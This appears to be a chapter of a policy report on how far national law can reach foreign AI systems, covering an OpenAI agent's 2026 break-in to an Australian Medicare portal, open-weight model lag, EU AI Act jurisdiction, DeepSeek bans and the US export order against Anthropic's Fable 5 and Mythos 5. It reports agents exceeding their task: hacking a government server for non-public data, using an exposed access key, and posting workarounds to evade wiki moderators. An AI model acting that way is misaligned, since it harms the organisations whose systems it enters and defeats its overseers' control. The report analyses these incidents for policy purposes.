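None of these controls would have protected Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government server there. OpenAI had not sold or released the model anywhere. It was an experimental model for internal use and ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

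During training and evaluation, OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed. Then it tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached patients' records.

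Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The dates below are in Australian time. The breach happened early in the morning in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
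| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

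More than half of those 97 days passed before OpenAI discovered its model's breach. It did so only because the attack on Hugging Face in July had prompted it to review old training and evaluation runs. It then waited another 29 days before telling the Australian government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it should have told those affected much sooner. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he apologised and promised that OpenAI would notify those affected immediately in future.

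The account that followed the wait was incomplete. On 10 September, OpenAI wrote to a Services Australia email address meant for tip-offs from the public, saying that a review had found no evidence of access to credentials. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) listed credentials among the items the model had retrieved from the portal, IT-Online reports. A government that relies on a foreign company to describe a breach may have to act on a description that later changes.

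Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), a Reuters report, described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

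Neither a ban on selling the model in Australia nor an Australian pre-release test would have made a difference, since OpenAI never meant to release the model. OpenAI could have prevented the breach by limiting which sites the agent could reach, or by watching the runs as they happened. Services Australia could have prevented it by fixing the flaw in its portal, and Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated". The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare had kept the same agent out of its non-public data. The portal case is therefore strong evidence that a country cannot keep out the effects of a foreign AI system by regulating which systems come in, but much weaker evidence that the country can do nothing. Ordinary computer security worked at one agency and failed at another, though a government has to protect every server because an agent needs only one opening.

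OpenAI agents had also used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in the state of Victoria. In Germany, researchers found that OpenAI agents had been using a public wiki as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that when moderators started deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers inferred from these visits that the company had found out and shut the agents down. If they are right, people in Germany struggled for weeks with a problem that the operator abroad could end quickly. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

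The Australian government has since announced plans for a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A duty to report incidents could shorten the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but it would also have to make companies monitor their agents to shorten the 54 days before the discovery.

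### How many months a restriction can buy

A government that restricts a closed model can delay the spread of its abilities only until somebody publishes an equally good open model. In July 2026, AISI estimated that delay at four to seven months for cyber tasks. On narrow tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the network, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best closed models for cyber work.

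Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind on this index since January. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had estimated the gap at three months. For cyber skills alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the gap at six to seven months in October, when the best open model was GLM-5.3. AISI had found the cyber gap narrower in July than through most of 2025. These analyses use different tests and models, so they don't show whether the gap is now growing or shrinking, but in all of them it is a matter of months.

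A lag of this kind is the time since a closed model first did what the open model can do now, and closed models have improved since then. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, using an index on which the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. Nobody could know how long open models would take to gain those nine points.

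AISI similarly warned that its own estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch's October figure partly checks the estimate. Six to seven months before that figure was published was mid-March to mid-April, so the best open model had at best just caught up with Mythos Preview about six months after AISI first tested it. That is near the upper end of AISI's range, and the true delay may be longer.

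If the lag is *L* months and the government acts *d* months after a model's release, the restriction is effective for at most *L* − *d* months. With AISI's figures, a rule that applies from the day of release works for four to seven months, and an order that takes two months to prepare works for two to five. A law that takes two years to pass comes too late for the models on sale when drafting began. Once in force, it does cover every new model from the day of its release, so people who rely on open models stay four to seven months behind for as long as the lag lasts.

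AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8, in four months and by about 2.8 in seven. If that rate continued, an attacker using the best open model, with a lag of four to seven months, could complete tasks about a third to a half as long as a closed model could.

The real gain could be smaller, because a foreign company might offer a closed model of the same quality within weeks, and a theft of the weights could end the delay immediately. A ban by a country that neither makes nor hosts the model could also leave that country less safe from cyber-attacks than before. If Britain alone banned GPT-6 Astra, for example, attackers elsewhere could still use it against British hospitals, whose security staff would no longer have access to it. Such a ban might still make sense against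 harms that depend on local use, such as a chatbot giving children dangerous advice.

Defenders can do a lot in a few months if they have the restricted model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) cites a report from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that Claude Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla added that these were not new kinds of flaw and that the model's advantage was speed and scale. A browser can update itself on millions of computers within days, but a hospital may run old equipment for years without patching it, so a few months is not enough time for such places.

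Defences can also go out of date in the meantime. In the *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years". The Australian Cyber Security Centre had noted in April that dividing a network into sections often stopped a model's progress. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra could take control of AISI's divided network, though a misconfigured router helped it.

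### Chips, data centres, power and payment

Very few companies can supply the chips needed to train a frontier model and serve it to millions of customers. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes machines that can print their finest features. A government with authority over one of these companies can restrict what other countries build. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times.

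Chinese developers nevertheless produced GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, which are a few months behind the frontier. The lag alone can't show whether the controls failed or kept China from closing the gap entirely, because it also reflects how much each developer spends, how well it trains its models, and how much it learns from closed models' answers.

Large data centres are easier to find than files. An H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A government can find a site that uses as much electricity as a small city, then inspect it or cut off its power. The 13 chips that hold one copy of a trillion-weight model draw about 9 kilowatts, roughly as much as three electric kettles and too little for an electricity company to notice. Governments can therefore control the training and large-scale use of models by monitoring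 buildings and electricity, but they can't stop a criminal group from running a single copy this way.

Running costs don't stop such a group either. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. With $10,000, an attacker could make about 118 attempts with the closed model or 8,400 with the open one. The open model didn't get as far in each attempt, and failing thousands of times at the same obstacle achieves little, but the lower price would greatly help someone attacking many different companies.

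Supervising agents also takes hardware. According to Information Age, OpenAI uses about 7,000 chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search roughly 50 petabytes of records for incidents like the one in Australia. A government can reach a company of that size through its offices, suppliers and bank accounts. Anonymous users of a downloaded model have none of these, and no company keeps records of what their agents do.

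A government can exert some control over hosted models through payments. It can forbid its banks from sending payments to a provider, or require the provider to verify its customers' identities. Resellers and free accounts weaken these rules, and the rules don't affect open weights, which are free to download.

All these points of control are in a few countries. The leading closed developers are mostly American, the leading open ones are mostly Chinese, and the chip supply chain runs through a few American, Dutch and East Asian companies. A country outside this group can regulate its own customers, companies and data centres, but it can't stop a frontier developer abroad from training a model.

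### How much of the argument survives

A country can contain a hosted AI model if the provider is based there. It can confine the model or shut it down, even after release. Other countries have less control. They can keep a hosted model out of most lawful business on their territory, but they can't keep out its effects, as Australia found with a model that was never on sale. They also can't make the provider offer a model that its own government wants to hold back, as Britain found with Mythos 5.1.

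One country can do very little to contain an open-weight model once the weights are public. No country can then recall the model, including the one where its developer is based. A government can still regulate large data centres on its territory and the products its companies build with the model. Such regulation covers most ordinary use of the model but very little deliberate criminal use.

A government can intervene before a model is published, but only against its own developers. If the United States held back every new American model, a Chinese company could still publish an equivalent several months later. China's government could stop that company, but no American law could force it to.

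## How far national law reaches a foreign AI system

A government can write a law about any company in the world, but it can enforce the law only if it has some power over the company or the people who use its products. It has four main tools for regulating a foreign AI system: setting conditions for selling the system in the country, blocking access to it, putting duties on local users and resellers, and penalising the developer through the developer's local property.

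### The four tools

A market-access rule requires a developer to meet certain conditions before it sells in a country, such as testing its model or handing over documents. The developer will comply if selling there is worth more to it than the cost of complying. If compliance costs €5 million a year, a developer that earns €500 million in the country will probably comply, and one that earns €2 million will probably leave. Countries with large markets can therefore require much more than those with small ones, though even they may get some products late or not at all.

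A developer can try to evade such a rule by denying that it has entered the market while leaving its website open to everyone. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek said that it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to, and was not subject to EU privacy law, according to *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), an order from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. The Garante answered that DeepSeek was unquestionably offering its service to people in Italy, so the law did apply.

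Governments can also use the cruder method of blocking, by ordering the developer to turn away local users, internet providers to cut off its website, or app stores to remove its app. When the Garante checked on the day of its order, DeepSeek's app had gone from the Italian Apple and Google stores, but the website still worked and existing users could still log in. Users can get around most blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), and blocking the developer's own website doesn't affect downloaded weights or copies that other companies host. The burden falls mostly on people who obey the law, because they lose a tool that their competitors abroad still have.

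A government can also put duties on people inside the country. It might forbid hospitals to use unapproved models, or require software sellers to disclose which model their product uses. Such duties are the easiest to enforce, even for open-weight models. But businesses have to trace which models are in their software and may have to replace them with more expensive ones. Sellers can also hide where a model came from, or may not know themselves if somebody has retrained and renamed it.

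Fines work only if the developer has assets in the country, such as an office, a bank account or money owed by customers. Italy fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €20 million in 2022, according to datenschutz notizen. France fined it the same amount that year, and added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied. Heavy fines may also lead companies to keep their staff and money elsewhere, which makes later fines harder to collect. The company's home government may retaliate as well.

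### Who falls under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act relies mainly on market access, backed by fines. It distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as GPT-6 Astra, from an AI system, which is the product people use, such as ChatGPT. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, as amended in 2026, the Act covers any provider that places a model or system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The Act also covers deployers, which are organisations in the EU that use AI systems in their work.

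"Placing on the market" means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time. The provider need not charge for it or have an office in Europe. Another recital to the Act lists API access and direct downloads as examples, so publishing a model's weights can qualify just as selling subscriptions can.

The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their AI system's output is "used in the Union". Suppose a Dutch employer sends job applications to a firm in India, whose software ranks the candidates and returns a list. Nobody has offered the software in Europe, but it affects people there. Recital 22 of the Act gives a similar example of work contracted to a company abroad. Without this rule, the employer could avoid the Act by having the same software run in another country.

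A recital in the EU's AI Act, part of the legislators' statement of their reasons, says the Act should cover output "intended to be used in the Union", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 2 doesn't contain the word "intended". If an American consultant uses AI to write a report for a client in Chicago, and the client forwards it to a colleague in Paris, the consultant seems to be covered under the article's wording but not the recital's. Recitals guide judges but don't bind them, so the EU's courts may have to decide.

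This rule applies to systems, not to general-purpose models, so Anthropic does not take on the Act's duties for model providers just because an American customer emails someone in Europe an answer from Mythos 5.1.

A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the Union before it places a general-purpose model on the market, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, the representative checks that the provider has written the required technical documents and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documents for ten years, and gives the AI Office information on request. If the provider breaks the Act, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. Officials therefore have a contact in the EU, but any fine still falls on the provider, and a hired representative's office holds none of the provider's assets for them to seize.

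### Three cases

An American company that sells access to a hosted model in Germany is clearly covered by the EU's AI Act. It has to appoint a representative, write the required documents and, if the model is classed as having systemic risk, assess and reduce the dangers. It must also notify the Commission of such a model while still developing it. The AI Office can demand access and seek fines, and the company's German revenue gives it a reason to comply. Its business customers in Germany have duties as deployers, but people who use the model privately have none. According to the European Commission, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

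The American company can also avoid the Act by not offering the model in Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

The EU AI Act probably also covers a Chinese company that publishes a model's weights for people in France to download. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 discuss what counts as placing a model on the market. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The Act exempts providers of most open-source models from several duties, including appointing a representative. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

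If the Chinese company ignored these rules, the AI Office could seek a fine but would struggle to collect it in Hangzhou. EU law has much more effect on a French business that builds the model into a product. According to PPC Land, if a developer explicitly excludes the EU market, the guidelines release it from its duties for a model that another company has built into a product for Europe.

In the third case, an American company is testing an agent in Texas, and the agent breaks into a hospital's server in Madrid, much as OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal. The company has not placed the agent's model on the EU market, so the duties of model providers don't apply. The agent's commands to the server may be "output", since the Act's definition of an AI system includes outputs that influence "virtual environments". But the hospital hardly "used" the commands, and nobody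 intended them for use in Spain.

The Act also exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. This exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that term refers to trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, so it doesn't include an unplanned break-in. Even if a court decided all these points in Spain's favour, most of the Act's duties for systems probably wouldn't apply to a general research agent, because they concern high-risk uses such as hiring.

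Spain would therefore have to rely on ordinary law against breaking into computers. Prosecutors might have trouble showing that any person intended the break-in, and most of the evidence would be in Texas. A company that sells other products in Spain would have good reason to cooperate and pay for the damage.

### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

Italy's block of ChatGPT in spring 2023 is the best natural experiment on blocking, because Italy lost the service almost overnight for about four weeks while its neighbours kept it. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied over 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the block and four after it began.

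Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. If the share of users who were active had fallen by three percentage points in Italy and by two elsewhere, the estimated effect of the block would be a fall of one point. The method assumes that without the block, Italy would have changed in the same way as its neighbours. To check this, the economists looked for differences in trend before the block and ran the same comparison on periods without one.

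On an average day, about 23% of the users did some productive work on the site. The block raised that share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a plausible range from −0.9 to +2.1. The study therefore found no overall effect, and the range makes a fall of more than about 4% in the number of active programmers unlikely. However, Italians resolved fewer reported bugs and requests. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were for two working days about 10% more likely to be active, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, though they accept that the tool may just have been a distraction.

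Kreitmeir and Raschky's first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), had suggested the opposite. It reported that programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days, but only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. The sample was just over 8,000 users, and the paper measured output only by software releases, which fewer than 3% of users published on a given day. The 2024 paper replaced this analysis.

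A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. Italians produced 6.4% less during the block, and the newest quarter of users produced 15.2% less. Intermediate and advanced users showed no significant fall in output.

Bonabi and colleagues say their results differ from the earlier paper's because they studied a longer period. That can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a fall of about 8% in the first week alone, which includes the days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The two teams also used different measures. One recorded whether a programmer did anything on a given day, and the other recorded how much each programmer did in a week, so if a programmer logged in as usual but wrote less code, only the second measure would show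 the drop. This difference in measures doesn't easily explain why beginners did better in one study and worse in the other. The block probably reduced programmers' output by no more than a few per cent, if at all, and its effect on beginners is unclear.

Many Italians looked for a way round the block on ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with other EU countries and found that Google searches about VPNs, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 52 points on the first working day and averaged about 21 points higher over the week. The number of people using Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to the Tor network that are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. These figures don't measure how many ChatGPT users got past the block, since people who searched for VPNs may not have used one and the economists had no daily data on VPN use.

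The studies are also limited to public projects on GitHub, and programmers are better at bypassing a block than most people. Programmers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. Programmers also depend on AI far more now than they did in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old, so the same block would probably disrupt their work more today.

Although users evaded the block, it led OpenAI to respond to the authority's privacy concerns, and the authority let the service return. A block that determined users can evade may still cut a company off from many ordinary customers, but this puts pressure on the company only if it wants those customers.

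### The restrictions on DeepSeek

The same Italian authority had less leverage over DeepSeek, which had named no representative in the EU and stored users' data in China. In January 2025 it ordered the company to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy, and threatened criminal penalties and fines. DeepSeek was more cooperative later that year with Italy's competition authority, AGCM. According to AGCM, the company attended a hearing in September and offered commitments. Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters summary, reports that these became binding and ended an investigation into whether DeepSeek had failed to warn users that its answers could be false. DeepSeek had little to seize in Italy, but may have negotiated because the competition authority was asking for less.

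Most governments have restricted DeepSeek only for their own employees.

| Place | When | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | Order to stop processing the data of people in Italy |
| Australia | February 2025 | Ban on all government devices |
| Taiwan | February 2025 | Ban in government departments |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Blocks in several ministries; suspension of new downloads until late April |
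| Germany | June 2025 | Request to Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | Ban in public administration |
| Netherlands | By July 2025 | Ban on use of the app by civil servants |
| At least 17 US states | By November 2025 | Bans on government systems or devices |
| US federal civilian agencies | July 2026, public in October | Ban on use and purchase, including products built with DeepSeek |

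South Korea got further than Italy by suspending only new downloads. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had not taken some of the country's data-protection rules into account, and downloads resumed after about ten weeks. As with ChatGPT in Italy, the regulator used a partial block to get a specific change from a company.

The American order is the broadest example of duties on local users. The Secretary of Homeland Security issued it on 26 July 2026 and the department published it in October, according to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies*. Agencies must remove DeepSeek's products immediately and have 60 days to ask for exceptions. The order does not cover the military or the intelligence services, which the department has no power to direct. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek under the order, according to Infostart's *Csúnyán odavágott Kínának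 az USA AI-ügyben, nem is maradt el a válasz* (2026). The order's legal basis is a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases.

The department mainly worried that users' questions and personal details could end up on servers in China, where the state has broad power to inspect them. Running the weights on an American server mostly removes that risk. The order nevertheless covers third-party products developed with DeepSeek's models, partly because the department fears that the models could contain malware. ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that the order also applies to contractors and subcontractors. Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that this breadth raised significant questions about tracing the origins of software, and that the requirements would have to be clear and technically enforceable.

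Enforcement will be hard because a subcontractor may have used a DeepSeek model to write a small part of a program and kept no record of it. The finished code may not show which model wrote it. The government can ask suppliers to certify that they have not used DeepSeek, and punish those that lie, but many suppliers will certify this without being able to check it.

China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" if it substantially harmed Chinese interests. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted much higher AI costs for American agencies and contractors. The newspaper has an interest in saying so, but AISI measured a low price per task for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so some increase is plausible for anyone who was using it. Ma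 also thought Washington could keep the models out of federal agencies without stopping their wider use.

### Whether strict rules spread or drive developers away

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. The EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, so few large companies want to give up that market. If making a separate European version costs more than following the strict rules everywhere, a company will apply those rules worldwide. It may then ask its own government for similar rules, so that its competitors have to follow them too. The opposite prediction is regulatory arbitrage, in which developers move to whichever country has the weakest rules.

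The Brussels effect should be strong for rules about how AI models are developed and weak for rules about their features. Training a frontier model is expensive, and a developer usually trains it once for all its customers. If the EU requires a risk assessment or a security measure during development, customers in Brazil benefit too. But a developer can cheaply switch off a feature for European internet addresses, or launch there a few months late.

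Moving abroad does little to help a company avoid a rule about sales. An American company that sells in Germany has the same duties under the Act whether it stays in California or moves to Dubai or Paris, because the rule depends on where its customers are. A company that wants to avoid the rule has more to gain by withholding the product from Europe.

Companies have delayed or restricted AI products in the EU, though not always because of AI law. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU that July. Anthropic brought Claude to Europe in May 2024, about ten months after opening its chat service to the American and British public. Bonabi and colleagues give both European dates, which contradict Kreitmeir and Raschky's statement that Italians could use these chatbots during Italy's ChatGPT block. The AI Act came into force only in August 2024,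 so privacy law and commercial priorities are more likely causes of both delays. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, an open-weight model, under a licence that gave no rights to individuals or companies based in the EU, though they could use products that others had built with it.

All these cases support the view that companies will treat Europe differently when it is easy to do so, but not the prediction that developers will leave. The delays ended, and Google and Anthropic both decided that European customers were worth the effort.

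The best recent evidence for the Brussels effect is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and their commitments to assess and reduce serious risks apply to models they sell worldwide. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land, but it must still comply with the Act, and the Commission accepts other adequate ways of doing so. The leading American companies had safety policies before the code existed, so it is hard to tell how much the code made them change.

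Other governments have passed similar laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies without a Korean office to appoint a local representative, much as the EU does. Korean legislators may have followed the EU's example or arrived at the requirement independently.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postpones part of the EU's own AI law, the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as ranking job applicants move from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products move from August 2027 to August 2028. One official reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

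The delay weakens the Brussels effect for high-risk systems, because companies have less reason to adopt a rule worldwide before it applies in Europe. It may also encourage other governments to wait. But the same regulation added two prohibitions and gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. It also kept August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models, whose rules seemed most likely to spread.

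Arbitrage is a greater danger for rules about training and internal use, because they apply where the developer's computers are, not where its customers are. If France alone limited the size of training runs, a French developer could rent computers in Texas and sell the finished model in Paris. The EU could prevent this by making the limit a condition of sale, since developers would then have to obey it wherever they trained. If a small country did the same, developers would probably choose not to sell the model there.

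## When a national order met a global service: the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government's power to regulate a foreign developer depends on the size of its own market, but the developer's home government can simply give an order. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours nobody could use them, including Americans.

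### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against dangerous requests, especially those about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and met no objection.

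On Thursday evening Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

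The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. In the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

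Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It could have blocked internet addresses outside the United States, but that would not have distinguished a French student in Boston from her American roommate. Even a passport would not establish who counted as a foreign person, because export law excludes foreign citizens with US permanent residence from that category.

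Business customers made the task harder because many of them reach a model through their own software, which passes on requests from employees, contractors or customers whom Anthropic never sees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned such businesses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they might have to control these indirect uses as well as direct logins. Any check would also make mistakes. If ten million foreigners tried to use a model and a check wrongly admitted one in a thousand, 10,000 would get in, and the company could face penalties for each.

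Anthropic might have kept a few customers connected by checking their nationalities individually. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But manual checks could not have kept a mass-market service running that evening, and the company risked prosecution if it made a mistake.

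### What American export law covers

An export control is a national rule that forbids the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreigners or requires a licence for it. The main American statute for civilian items with possible military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. A company that wants to ship a controlled machine abroad applies to BIS for a licence, and officials consider the machine, the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

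An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If a factory in Ohio gives controlled technical drawings to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to India, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule applies to any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, and that the export counts as going to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

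Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS can send such a letter without publishing a rule or inviting comments, and the requirement applies immediately. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Greenberg Traurig, there is no known earlier use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

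The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about those services. But the law firm found no precedent for using a rule about a few hostile countries to restrict every foreigner, regardless of how they intended to use the model.

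### Why a hosted model fits the rules badly

A control on Anthropic's weights would have been easy to justify, since the weights are the technology itself. It would have had little effect on customers and restricted only the foreign employees who work with the weights. Rozenshtein points out that the company might need some of those employees to fix the problem that worried the government.

To cut off customers, Commerce had to treat the use of a model as a release of the model, although users see neither its weights nor its source code. But BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown reports that all three opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The House of Representatives had also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give BIS power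 over remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

Commerce could answer by pointing to distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. If a foreign laboratory could copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, giving it access might amount to giving away the technology bit by bit. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules already treat a similar case differently. With a lot of work, a programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version that a computer runs, yet showing the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

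Rozenshtein suggests another argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be technology. This avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and most chatbot questions have nothing to do with controlled items. Under this argument, a ban on all foreign use would be lawful only as a precaution, if the filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers.

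The law as written seems to favour the critics, but no court had time to decide. An order of this kind can have most of its effect before a judge considers whether it is legal. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). A week later the government withdrew the order, which left little for a court to stop.

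### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar, made the fullest public case for the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the weakness, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government acted "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, because it presented itself as the safety-first laboratory and had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, but put keeping a consumer product on sale ahead of safety.

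This criticism has some force. When Anthropic introduced the first Mythos model, it argued that the model was too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 then made the same class of model available to the public behind filters. If those filters failed badly, the danger Anthropic had described would be real. The security researcher Peter Girnus said the company had written "the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

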